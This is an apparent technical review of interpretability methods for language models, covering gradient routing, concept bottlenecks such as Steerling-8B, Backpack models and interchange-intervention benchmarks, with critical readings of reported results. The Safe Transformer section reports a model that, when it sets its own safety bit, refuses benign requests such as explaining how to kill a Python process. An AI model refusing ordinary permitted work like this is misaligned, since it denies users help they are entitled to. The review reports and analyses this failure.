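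Cloud and colleagues did this by adding −30 to the entry after layer 10 while the model generated text from only a start marker. They call the added number a steering scalar, whereas the usual steering vector has a value for every dimension. They printed five samples of 150 tokens with steering and five without. The unsteered samples were about self-esteem, a carriage journey, phone apps, friendship and lifts, with no mention of California. Four of the five steered samples mentioned California. Two of these were about Californian farming and wine, one began with a grandmother in California and moved on to a weather map, and one listed states that receive federal money for education. The fifth steered sample was about the vagus nerve.

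Here, one original dimension of the residual stream controls a topic, or something close to it, which none of the studies of ordinary models had found. But the evidence is only five samples, and generating text with no preceding text is the easiest case. According to Shafran and Geva's analysis, the same intervention should have much less effect after an opening that makes "California" very unlikely.

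The steered text is also poor. One sample opens with "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida." The unsteered samples ramble too, so it's hard to tell how much of this is due to steering. The paper doesn't report whether steering left other properties, such as tone, tense or fluency, unchanged. It also doesn't compare this model's loss with that of a model trained without routing, so the effect of reserving the dimension on overall performance is unknown.

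### California or US states?

The dimension's concept seems broader than its label, judging by the list of nearest tokens. Thirteen of the first twenty tokens name other US states. Five of those states rank above Sacramento, the capital of California, and Peru ranks above Hollywood. The full list of 300 includes California-related words such as "Yosemite", "almonds" and "Schwarzenegger", but also "Kerala", "Switzerland", "timeout" and "villain". "US states" or even "places" would be a better label for much of the list. Cloud and colleagues themselves describe the steered text as about "California and states".

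The paper gives the order of the tokens but not their similarities, so Oregon could be almost as close to the axis as California or much farther from it. A better test would be to push entry 0 after "Portland is the largest city in". If "Oregon" gained as much as "California", the dimension would control whether the model names a state, but not which one.

The masks depended on the next word rather than the subject of the passage, so the model learned to use entry 0 to predict a word. It may produce passages about California only because a text that keeps mentioning the state has to be about something related to it. Routing by topic would require masking whole passages, including words like "the" that have little to do with the topic. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their word-by-word masks ignore context and that some problems may need masks based on the whole sequence.

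### Absorption

The model learned to use entry 0 for "Oregon" although nobody had routed that word. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, which is different from the feature absorption seen in sparse autoencoders. They propose the following explanation:

1. Routing a few examples to one part of the network creates a feature there that is useful for a wider range of text.
2. Because the forward pass has no masks, this feature also helps to predict related text that nobody routed.
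3. The error on that text falls, so there is less pressure to learn the same feature elsewhere.

For instance, "the governor of" might precede either state. If the model has learned to lower entry 0 after this phrase, giving "Oregon" a negative value in its own entry 0 reduces the loss when Oregon comes next.

The token list supports the first two steps but doesn't establish the third, because the model could also encode the concept in other dimensions. Holding entry 0 at zero and checking whether the model can still predict "California" would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

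Cloud and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment on removing knowledge. They trained a small transformer on children's stories and routed words from stories about trees and forests to extra neurons, which they later deleted. They left some of these stories unlabelled, so the model learned from them in the ordinary way. After the deletion, the model was worse at predicting these stories than a model trained on everything except the labelled tree stories. The extra neurons must therefore have absorbed some of what the model learned from the unlabelled ones.

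The model's other stories also got worse, especially when the researchers had routed more text. Although they briefly retrained the model after the deletion, one story about a girl named Lily included the words "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

A larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, had a similar problem. The researchers routed 20 words connected with virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so the immediate damage was not specific to virology. After some retraining on both kinds of text, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology texts and 0.03 higher on web pages. This suggests that the neurons contained more biology than anything else, but the comparison is uneven because the retraining used thousands of web passages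 and only two biology texts.

Absorption helps when the aim is to remove a subject without labelling every text about it. It's a drawback when one dimension should mean one thing, because the label doesn't determine how broad a concept the dimension will learn. Routing "Oregon" to its own entry might keep the two states apart, though both entries might still respond to states in general.

### Several topics and larger models

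Cloud and colleagues speculate that routing many words to many neurons could make representations transparent throughout a network, but they suspect that a naive attempt would raise the training loss a lot. Their method of masking activations may be part of the problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) masks the derivatives of the weights instead, for two reasons. Blocking an activation also changes the derivatives for all the weights before it, which disrupts learning. Blocking it also fails to stop updates to the matrix that carries the neurons' output back to the residual stream, so information leaks into weights that should not change.

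Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment with several concepts in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics, such as aliens. They gave four of the topics a module each, made up of extra neurons in every layer. On a story about one of these topics, they updated that topic's module more often than the shared weights, which they sometimes froze entirely.

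Deleting one topic's module left the model performing almost identically, on that topic and the others, to a model that had never seen stories on that topic. This is good evidence that removing one topic can spare the others. But the experiment deleted whole modules rather than single dimensions, and it measured only how well the model predicts stories. It doesn't show that strengthening a module would make the model write about its topic, or that the tone would stay the same if it did.

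Roland and colleagues also used the method to remove virology knowledge from models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and it worked at every size they tested. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) routed a behaviour, cheating on tasks, rather than a topic to removable neurons in models with up to 32 billion parameters (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*). Neither project repeated the steering scalar experiment, and the evidence for it still comes from one word in one model.

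### A single safety bit

One can also add a new dimension instead of reserving an existing one. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) puts a small module in the middle of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters. The module produces a safety bit s, which is 1 if the model should help and 0 if it should refuse, and some unlabelled bits like those in Fleuret's Free Transformer. The upper layers receive the bits through an extra attention block.

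Training had two stages. In the first, the module learned to compute s from 18,000 safe and 18,000 unsafe prompts, while the original model stayed frozen. In the second, the researchers used 9,000 ordinary prompts, pairing each one once with a helpful answer and s = 1, and once with a stock refusal such as "I can't do that" and s = 0. Because the prompt was the same in both cases, only s indicated which reply the model should give.

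They tested the result on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, many of them chosen to be easily confused:

| | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set to 0 by hand | 0% | 100% |
| Bit computed by the model | about 33% | 99.5% |

Setting the bit by hand controls almost perfectly whether the model refuses, but the bit is a much less reliable indicator of whether a prompt is safe. When the model set the bit itself, it refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. The labels for detecting unsafe prompts and for controlling refusals came from separate training stages, so success at one didn't guarantee success at the other.

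Isolation is hard to judge in this design, because a stock refusal has no topic or tone to preserve. With the bit at 1, the model can still be compared with the original, and it did worse on some tests. Its score fell from 36.1% to 24.0% on school mathematics problems and from 46.2% to 41.7% on a broad knowledge test. Feng and colleagues attribute the drops to both the added module and the narrow training data.

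Changing the unlabelled bits altered the wording of a poem but not the answer to a factual question, which contradicts the paper's claim that these bits carry the meaning of the text. The bits are random when the model generates text, so they can't carry information about the prompt. Its meaning must reach the upper layers by another route.

The researchers suggest training similar bits to control whether the style is formal or casual, or whether code is in C or Python. Training a topic bit would require pairs of answers to the same prompt, one about sport and one about something else, matched in tone and length. Otherwise, the bit could learn to change tone and length as well.

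### Anchoring concepts with an extra loss

Another method leaves the derivatives and the architecture alone and adds terms to the loss. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried it on small autoencoders that turn a colour's red, green and blue values into a code z of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1. To put red on the first axis, they chose the anchor v = (1, 0, 0, 0) and added a penalty for examples labelled as red:

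1 − z · v

This is 0 if the code is exactly at the anchor, 1 if it is at right angles to it, and 2 if it points the opposite way. A separate penalty keeps the codes of different colours from bunching together. Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples had the label "red", and some of those labels were wrong.

They then removed red by deleting all the weights that write to or read from the first dimension. The squared error for red rose by 0.33, about what you'd expect from guessing a colour at random. The error didn't rise for lime, purple, black, grey or white, but it rose by 0.34 for cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the autoencoder had put it at the negative end of the same axis, which anchoring red there did not prevent.

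The remedy was to penalise every example, labelled or not, for using the reserved dimension:

z₁²

Another term penalised codes that pointed towards the anchor. These penalties dominated early in training and cleared the axis, and the pull on red examples dominated later. Deleting the dimension now raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan and the other five colours intact. A language model could have the same problem if sport were at one end of an axis and an unrelated subject at the other, as Liu and Han found with the two sides of their ICA components. Holding the entry at zero would then remove both subjects.

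These results come from the best of 60 training runs. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity as the share of the variation in error across colours that could be explained by a simple function of each colour's similarity to red. That run scored 0.98, but the average was 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the separation is not yet reliable even for colours.

Colours are also unusually easy to label and compare. Fraser and Wielopolski expect language to be harder, because similarity in meaning depends on context and people disagree about labels. For transformers, they suggest labelling whole passages and applying a weak pull to every token, but it is still unclear which layers to constrain.

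## Models that build each prediction from a sum of concept vectors

The effect of a dimension on the output is easy to calculate only at the last step of a transformer. Some researchers therefore redesign the model so that its last vector is a weighted sum of learned vectors:

λ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + …

If γ(y) is again the unembedding column for token y, the token's score is

c₁(v₁ · γ(y)) + c₂(v₂ · γ(y)) + c₃(v₃ · γ(y)) + …

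Each weight c is a dimension with a fixed effect on each word's score. Raising c₁ by 1 raises the score of "goal" by v₁ · γ("goal"), whatever the text is about. Gradient routing gives no such formula for the entry it reserves. But the formula doesn't ensure that v₁ affects only sporting words, or that c₁ is high only when the text is about sport.

### Backpack language models

In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) gave every token in the vocabulary 16 "sense vectors" that don't depend on context. A transformer uses the text so far to compute a non-negative weight for each sense vector of each token in it. The model predicts the next token from the weighted sum of these vectors, which has 1,600 terms after 100 tokens.

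The senses have no labels during training. To interpret one, the researchers listed the words whose scores it raises most. One sense of "science" raises the scores of "fiction" and "denial", another those of "replication" and "citation", and a third that of "religion". The same sense number often has a similar effect for different tokens. For example, sense 12 raises the scores of related words, and sense 3 raises the scores of words that often come next, such as "cutter" after "pizza".

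A Backpack needs more parameters than a plain transformer. The largest one has 170 million, of which 124 million compute the weights and nearly all the rest produce the senses. It predicted web text as well as a plain transformer with 124 million parameters, with a perplexity of 20.1 against 20.2, but took about 1.4 times as long to run. It was better at predicting words that depend on distant context and worse on a grammar test, scoring 76% against 82%. Having several senses per token was essential, since a smaller Backpack had a perplexity of 38.6 with one sense and 26.0 with 16.

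Hewitt and colleagues also tried to control topic. For a topic such as "arts & culture", they ranked all the sense vectors by how much each one raises the model's scores for the words "arts" and "culture". At the strongest setting, they roughly tripled the weights of the top 40% of the model's about 804,000 sense vectors, which is more than 300,000 vectors, then lowered the weights again as words on the topic appeared.

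A classifier judged 500 texts for each of 17 topics. The share on the requested topic rose from 7% to 35%, while MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text (1 is best), fell from 0.92 to 0.83. A slower, gradient-based method applied to the plain transformer reached 38%, but its MAUVE score fell from 0.95 to 0.41. The Backpack therefore gave a better trade-off, though the classifier accepted some poor texts, including one for the topic of fashion that consists almost entirely of the word "fashion".

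Some narrower properties do have their own sense. For job words such as "nurse" and "CEO", sense 10 makes pronouns that fit the gender stereotype more likely. In sentences such as "My CEO said that", the model favoured "he" over "she" or the reverse by an average factor of 4.3. Setting sense 10 of the job word to zero lowered this factor to 2.9. In the plain transformer, removing a gender direction from the job word's embedding lowered it only from 7.0 to 6.7.

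These edits have predictable effects because each sense always raises or lowers the scores of the same words. But the weights come from an ordinary transformer, so the sum doesn't show why the model gave one sense more weight than another. Hewitt and colleagues write that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that they believe no architecture is.

### iBERT

In *iBERT*, Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025) adapted the design to an encoder, which turns sentences into vectors but doesn't write text. Each token has eight sense vectors, and its contextual representation is a sparse, non-negative mixture of the senses of all the tokens in the sentence. They trained the model to predict missing words, then taught it style using groups of three sentences, two in the same style and one in a contrasting style.

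With inputs of up to 128 tokens, the best version scored 38.3% on STEL, a benchmark of how well embeddings capture style, and a BERT model trained on the same data scored 31.6%. With up to 512 tokens, the scores were 38.9% and 30.6%. When the training examples had no style labels and showed only which texts shared an author, the two models scored about the same. BERT was slightly better at recognising authors from longer texts.

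Each sense specialised in a family of styles rather than a single style. One responded most to humour, sarcasm, metaphor and offensiveness, and another to misspellings and missing capitals. Anand and colleagues tested whether they could edit one family alone by removing each sense in turn and measuring how far sentences with a style remained from the average sentence without that style.

Removing the sense for misspellings and missing capitals cut this distance by 66% for its own two styles. The average distance for all other styles also fell, from 0.414 to 0.324, or 22%. The same table reports a 4% increase for those other styles, which suggests almost perfect isolation, but that figure is an average of percentage changes, in which rises and falls cancel out. Removing any one of the eight senses cut the average distance for other styles by 22% to 41%. For the sense matched to determiners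 and certainty, the cut was 29% for other styles and only 7% for its own. Removing a sense therefore usually weakened its own styles most, but often affected the others substantially.

### Concept bottlenecks and the Steerling library

People name the senses in Backpack and iBERT after training, but a concept bottleneck model is trained with concepts that already have names. Koh and colleagues introduced the idea for classification in 2020. One network scores an input on a list of labelled concepts, and another predicts the answer from those scores alone. Researchers later built bottlenecks into generative models. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) explains that a person can steer such a model by replacing the value of a single concept.

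The largest language model of this kind is Steerling-8B, with about eight billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs built it. The model fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, and can fill them in any order within a block. The researchers also tested the concept design on ordinary models that predict one token after another.

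They first needed a list of concepts, and then labels from that list for over a trillion tokens of text. A language model wrote 14 million different short tags for 44 million passages. The team sorted these tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels, nearly all for subject matter and about 80 for tone. The team then trained a classifier to assign these labels to about 11 billion passages, most around 150 tokens long.

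The labels are usable but noisy. A language model rated their relevance to passages outside the classifier's training data at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. In a small blind test covering 34 concepts, people saw the words most typical of each concept and rated how well several names fitted them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

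The concepts also overlap, because the list deliberately includes both broad themes, such as machine learning, and narrow ones, such as a particular machine learning technique. A text about a football match could activate several sporting concepts, so even here a single number may not capture how much a text is about sport.

### An exact sum

Steerling-8B's concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the unembedding matrix. It splits the last vector h into three parts:

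h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ is a weighted sum of the 33,732 named concept vectors, with weights between 0 and 1. The unknown part û is the same kind of sum over 101,196 further vectors, whose meanings the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. The final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

For example, suppose the model is choosing between "goal", "wonderful" and "oven", and three concepts are active: sport with a weight of 0.6, praise with 0.5, and an unnamed concept with 0.4. At a weight of 1, the sport vector would add 3 to the score of "goal", 0.5 to "wonderful" and −1 to "oven". Multiplying these numbers by 0.6 gives the first row below, and the other rows follow the same way.

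| | goal | wonderful | oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport (0.6) | 1.8 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Praise (0.5) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Unnamed concept (0.4) | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total score | 2.5 | 1.3 | −0.1 |

If these were the only words, their probabilities would be 73%, 22% and 5%. Raising the weight of sport from 0.6 to 1, with the other rows unchanged, changes the scores to 3.7, 1.5 and −0.5, and the probabilities to 89%, 10% and 1%. One can calculate this without running the model again. An exact sum also makes overlap between concepts visible, though it doesn't prevent it. Here the sport vector slightly favours praise, so the odds of "wonderful" against any word that sport doesn't affect rise by 22%.

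The three parts always add up to h because the model calculates the residual ε as h − k̂ − û. This would be true even if the concept vectors were random, so the decomposition is informative only if the concepts account for most of the prediction and match their names. Someone who edits a weight also needs to keep the old residual, because recalculating it would cancel the edit's effect on the prediction.

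Madsen and colleagues encouraged the model to rely on the concepts by randomly dropping the residual during training. They also tried a version with no residual, where every prediction had to come from the concepts, but performance dropped enough that they kept the residual.

### Four losses

During most of the training, the model minimises the sum of four losses:

1. The language modelling loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct tokens a low probability.
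2. The concept loss compares the weights of the named concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model first combines the weights k at the passage's masked tokens into 1 − Π(1 − k), the probability that the concept occurs at least once. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss is low if this probability is high for labelled concepts and low for all others.
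3. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the concepts in the labels.
4. The independence loss penalises covariance between the entries of k̂ and those of û, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones.

The independence loss treats all the named concepts together, as one vector, so it does nothing to separate sport from praise or from football. If the sport and praise vectors pointed in almost the same direction, k̂ could still be uncorrelated with û and the loss could be zero. None of the other losses directly requires the named vectors to be distinct either. The concept loss rewards detecting sport and praise separately, which affects when each weight is high but not which words each vector promotes.

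Madsen and colleagues write that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. But 134,928 concept vectors can't all be at right angles to each other in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many must overlap. As a result, the concepts don't have separate effects on the output, even though each has its own weight.

### Concept leakage

A concept's weight can also carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the sport weight is 0.7 for unfavourable match reports and 0.9 for favourable ones. Later calculations can then recover both topic and tone from one number, as they could from the packed representation in the scoring examples. Leakage arises because any information that helps to predict words can lower the language modelling loss, whatever the weight's label. Madsen and colleagues describe a sport concept that also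 encodes gender. The calculated effect of changing its weight would be correct, but its name would be an incomplete description.

Koh and colleagues dealt with leakage by training the concept detector separately and giving the predictor the true labels. Steerling-8B used a weaker version of this method, called teacher forcing, during the first stage of training. The model replaced its own weights for the named concepts with the labels, with a probability that started at 1 and fell to 0.5. Each label is either 0 or 1, so it can't also carry information about tone.

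In the next stage it fell to zero, because there are no labels when people use the model. From then on, the language modelling loss could again push extra information into the weights, with only the concept loss opposing it. The concept loss would barely change if the weight on one token rose from 0.7 to 0.9 when another token in the passage had already brought the combined probability near 1. None of Madsen and colleagues' four evaluation measures tests for leakage directly. One could test for it by training a probe to predict tone from the sport weight alone, on texts where tone and sport are unrelated.

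### The measures of interpretability

Two of the four measures are the concept loss and the independence loss on new text. The third, concept contribution, is the share of a token's score that comes from the concepts, named or unnamed:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the example, the named concepts contribute 2.0 to the score of "goal", the unnamed one 0.4 and the residual 0.1, so concepts account for 2.4/2.5 = 0.96 of the total. Swapping the named and unnamed contributions would give the same result. Steerling-8B's 0.876 on this measure therefore shows that the residual contributes fairly little, but not how much of a prediction comes from named concepts, which an auditor needs to know to explain why the model wrote something.

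The fourth measure, concept alignment, tests whether a concept's vector promotes suitable words. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens whose scores the vector raises most match the concept's name and description. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77, a little below the rating for vectors that mostly represent the concept with minor noise. This is good evidence about the vectors, because no loss in the main training directly ties a concept's vector to particular words. But the rating covers only the top tokens, so a sport vector could score 5 and still slightly raise the scores of thousands of cheerful words further down the list.

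Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well. The loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. The labelling classifier assigned about eight concepts per passage in its own test. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.0023.

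### Scaling and its cost

Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model with and without the concept module, at four levels of computation each, to see how the module affects larger models. One kind predicts tokens from left to right, and the other, like Steerling-8B, fills in masked tokens. For left-to-right models, the lowest achievable loss fell with computation C roughly as C^−0.060 without the module and C^−0.070 with it.

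The list of concepts has the same length at every model size, so the module accounts for 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and about 4% in Steerling-8B. The module holds small models back the most, and this effect shrinks as the models grow, which makes their improvement look faster. The steeper fall therefore doesn't mean that the module helps. Madsen and colleagues give the same explanation and conclude that interpretability imposes a small, fixed offset instead of a growing penalty.

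They also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's results. Its training took about 250 times as much computation as the largest level in the sweep. The best formula predicted a loss of 2.61 nats per token, and the actual loss was 2.72. For the interpretability measures, they fitted two sets of curves, one based on computation alone and one on model size and the number of training tokens.

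| | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and tokens | Steerling-8B | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The most encouraging finding is that all four measures improved with computation in the small models. But the curves based on computation explain only 49% to 75% of the variation between models, and several don't bend enough to show where the improvement will stop. The curves based on size and tokens fit better, explaining 62% to 94%. The paper emphasises that the independence loss was better than predicted from computation, but it was much worse than predicted by the better-fitting curve based on size and tokens.

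The measures didn't all improve during Steerling-8B's training either. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the main run, then fell, and the independence loss rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues blame the combination of a schedule that masked too many tokens and the decline in teacher forcing. A second stage of training cut the independence loss by 19%, but instruction training then raised it to its highest value in the table. The named and unnamed parts of the final chat model therefore overlap more than before.

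On seven standard benchmarks, the model averaged 51.6% before instruction training. Six older open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% (Llama 2) to 67.3% (OLMo 2), almost 16 points above the model. All six used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the concept module. The fairest comparison would be with an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same text without the module.

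### Steering Steerling

Given the exact sum, one might expect users to steer Steerling-8B by setting a concept's weight. The steering rule in the paper works differently. It takes the vector K_c of the chosen concept, scales it to length 1, and adds it to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

h ← h + γ K_c/‖K_c‖

The strength γ is set so that the vector's largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for every concept. This is ordinary steering, except that the direction is one of the model's own parameters. The later layers transform the added vector before it reaches the concept module, so the exact sum can't be used to predict the result. The weights of praise and every other concept may change along with the weight of sport.

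The first tests went badly. Madsen and colleagues steered the model towards 72 random concepts. A language model gave each generated text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. They combined the two average ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low. For comparison, they put the concept's name and description in the prompt instead of steering the model.

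| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| First stage, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First stage, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering after the first stage produced more of the concept than prompting did, but worse text. For roughly a third of the concepts, adding the concept's vector did not activate the concept's weight at any strength. Evidently, the vector through which a concept affects words is not always one that the model detects as that concept. Liu and Han's reading and writing maps differ in the same way.

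Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model had never been trained with such additions. In the second stage they therefore added short phases of steering training on about 400 million tokens, each with its own concept label. The model received a concept's vector at the tokens that expressed it, and two extra losses trained it to raise the concept's weight and to predict words typical of the concept. In a controlled comparison, the steering training raised the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24, but it raised the quality rating from 0.99 to 1.14. The finished second-stage model's combined score was about the same as prompting had achieved before the steering training.

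To suppress a concept, the model subtracts its vector from the hidden state and also lowers the scores of the words that the vector makes more likely. Subtracting the concept's effect from every score would raise the scores of words that the vector makes less likely. In the example above, this would lower the score of "goal" by 3 but raise that of "oven" by 1, making "oven" the most likely of the three words. When Madsen and colleagues tried this with a concept for academic publishing, it raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem". They therefore apply a ReLU to the effects first, which sets negative effects to zero and leaves the score of "oven" unchanged. The score of "wonderful" still falls by 0.5, so suppressing sport also slightly reduces praise.

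Like the tests by Zheng and colleagues, these ratings don't cover side effects on properties such as tone. Setting a weight directly would test a single dimension more cleanly, and Steerling-8B allows this. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside evaluation, describes an interface that replaces the model's concept weights with values the user chooses.

### Other designs

Most other concept bottlenecks for language are much smaller. Madsen and colleagues mention a 2025 system whose concepts for AG News match the dataset's four topic labels. Four concepts are enough for sorting news stories but far too few for a general language model. They also describe a 2026 model by Ley and colleagues that replaces named concepts with learned prototypes. Each prediction comes from a sparse, non-negative mixture of prototypes, and each prototype corresponds to a group of similar training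 examples. A user can look up those examples but has to work out what they have in common.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a harder test of topic steering, for models with 1.3 billion parameters. It covers 100 broad concepts, such as religion, space and war. The model continues 30 openings from news stories about business, technology, sport and science, so steering has to overcome an existing topic. A language model rates how fluent each continuation is and how far it moved towards the concept compared with an unsteered continuation of the same opening. Repeating this at many steering strengths shows how much fluency is lost for each gain in relevance.

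*TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a way to get usable dimensions without a list of concepts. It builds the rule of a TopK sparse autoencoder into the transformer, so that only the largest entries of a layer's vector stay active. The next layer receives a sum of a few learned vectors, one for each active entry. After the opening "Once upon a time", adding between 5 and 30 to one entry in layer 21 made the model write about energy, and raising another entry made it write about work. In these examples, a single original dimension controls something like a topic. But the researchers picked entries that were likely to have a recognisable effect, so the examples don't show how many entries behave this way. A story opening also allows almost any subject, so they don't show how the entries would perform in the middle of a news report.

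## Testing control and isolation by intervention

Most of the steering tests so far measured whether a concept appeared and whether the text stayed fluent, but not what else changed. Interchange interventions can test both control and isolation. The experimenter runs a model on two texts and copies part of one text's representation into the other's.

### Paris, Tokyo and the interchange intervention

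Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, explain the method with two cities. To test whether certain dimensions encode a city's continent, a researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records those dimensions at the last token of "Tokyo". The researcher then runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and overwrites the same dimensions at "Paris" with the recorded values. If the model answers "Asia" instead of "Europe", the dimensions control the continent. To test isolation, the researcher makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the dimensions also contain information about language.

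Each copied value comes from a real text, whereas steering can push a dimension to a value the model never produces. The combined vector can still be unnatural, because no text produces a vector with Tokyo's values in some dimensions and Paris's in the rest. The method works in any basis if one converts both vectors to the new coordinates, copies the chosen entries, and converts the result back.

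The RAVEL benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each. None of these attributes is the topic of a text. A test for topic could copy the supposed topic dimensions from a cooking review into a sports review, then check whether the continuation is about cooking and has the same sentiment as before.

### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

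Huang and colleagues score a set of dimensions chosen for an attribute A, such as continent. Call Paris the base and Tokyo the source, and let K be the number of attributes. Then

Cause(A) = P(the answer about A is the source's)

Iso(A) = 1/(K − 1) · Σ_{B ≠ A} P(the answer about B is still the base's)

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

Cause measures control and Iso measures isolation. If copying the continent dimensions changes the continent in 70% of prompts and preserves the other attributes in 90%, the Disentangle score is 80%.

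Because the Disentangle score averages Cause and Iso, an intervention that does nothing scores about 50%. It never changes the continent, so its Cause is 0 when the two cities are on different continents, and it doesn't change the other answers, so its Iso is nearly 1. Copying the entire vector would also score about 50% if it transferred every attribute perfectly.

### Learning which part to copy

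Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace from the effects of interchange interventions. It works as follows:

1. Choose a number k and start with k random directions at right angles to one another, stored as the rows of a matrix W.
2. Take the base vector h and the source vector h′, and replace the part of h that lies in the subspace: h_new = h − WᵀWh + WᵀWh′.
3. Run the rest of the model from h_new and measure how improbable it makes the source's answer.
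4. Adjust W to make that answer more probable, without changing the model, and repeat with other pairs.

The rotated pair from the first section shows why copying a subspace can change topic alone when copying an original dimension cannot. Suppose the base text has topic 0 and sentiment 1, stored as (−0.71, 0.71), and the source has topic 2 and sentiment 0, stored as (1.41, 1.41). Copying only the first stored number from the source gives (1.41, 0.71), which means topic 1.5 and sentiment −0.5. With k = 1, DAS could learn the direction (0.71, 0.71). Copying the component along it gives (0.71, 2.12), which means topic 2 and sentiment 1, the source's topic with the base's sentiment.

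However, this procedure does not train for isolation, since copying the whole vector would lower the loss just as much. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a loss for each of the other attributes. For example, when the prompt is about language, training makes the base's answer more probable after the intervention on continent.

Differential binary masking keeps the original dimensions and learns which ones to copy. It gives each dimension i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and blends the two vectors:

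h_new,i = (1 − w_i) h_i + w_i h′_i

Training gradually pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and a penalty favours masks that select few dimensions. The masks for BERT described earlier were trained on distances between vectors, whereas this one is trained on the model's answers. It also has a multi-task version with the same extra losses.

### The Llama 2 results

Huang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama2-7B, a model from 2023. One method used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 latents. They used probes to choose which SAE latents or principal components to copy. They tested every method on entities that were not in its training data and, separately, on new prompts about entities that were. The bottom row follows from the definitions.

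| | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Masked original dimensions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Masked original dimensions, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| No intervention (calculated) | about 50 | about 50 |

The paper's detailed results confirm that an intervention with almost no effect scores about 50. For the size of unseen objects, the mask for original dimensions had an Iso of 98.0 and a Cause of 2.0, which average to 50.0. For the birth years of unseen laureates, the figures were 98.6 and 0.3.

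By this standard, the SAE did slightly worse than leaving the model alone, and principal components did much worse. Multi-task DAS did better than leaving the model alone, but only by about 10 points on average for new entities, and its results varied widely between kinds of entity. For cities, it had a Cause of 57.1 and an Iso of 89.8, which is a partial separation. For verbs, its Iso was similar, at 90.2, but its Cause was only 8.8, so it had hardly learned to change anything.

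The successful features also spanned many dimensions. Huang and colleagues report that multi-task DAS reached high scores with about 4% of the model's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 160 directions. They tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions, and for most attributes either 512 or 2,048 worked best. Larger features generally gave more control and less isolation.

### Country and language

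Two pairs of city attributes were hard to separate even with multi-task DAS: country and language, and latitude and longitude. The same pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, which suggests that the cause is not any one method's training objective.

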